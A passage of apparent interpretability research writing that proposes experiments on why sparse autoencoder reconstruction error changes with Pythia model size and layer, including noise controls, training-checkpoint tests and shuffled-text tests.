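Lawson and colleagues came close to running the fixed-k half of this experiment. Their multi-layer autoencoders had 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 active latents. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B, FVU stayed between 0.081 and 0.106 with no clear trend, although all three explanations predict a rise. Using total FVU may have hidden a rise, since Delisle and Tan found that content FVU doubled over the same range of models while total FVU fell. A new experiment should report both scores.

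As a control, researchers could train identical autoencoders on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as each model's activations. If error on the noise increases with model size as much as error on the real activations does, the activations' dimension and spread of variance are enough to explain the increase, without assuming that larger models learn more features.

Pythia's public training checkpoints allow the opposite test, because the dimension stays fixed while the model learns. An increase in content FVU during training, beyond any increase in the matching noise, would point to learned structure.

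To test why some layers are harder to reconstruct, researchers could train autoencoders at every layer on ordinary text and on shuffled text. If context makes the middle layers harder to reconstruct, shuffling should remove most of their extra error and change the error in the early layers very little.
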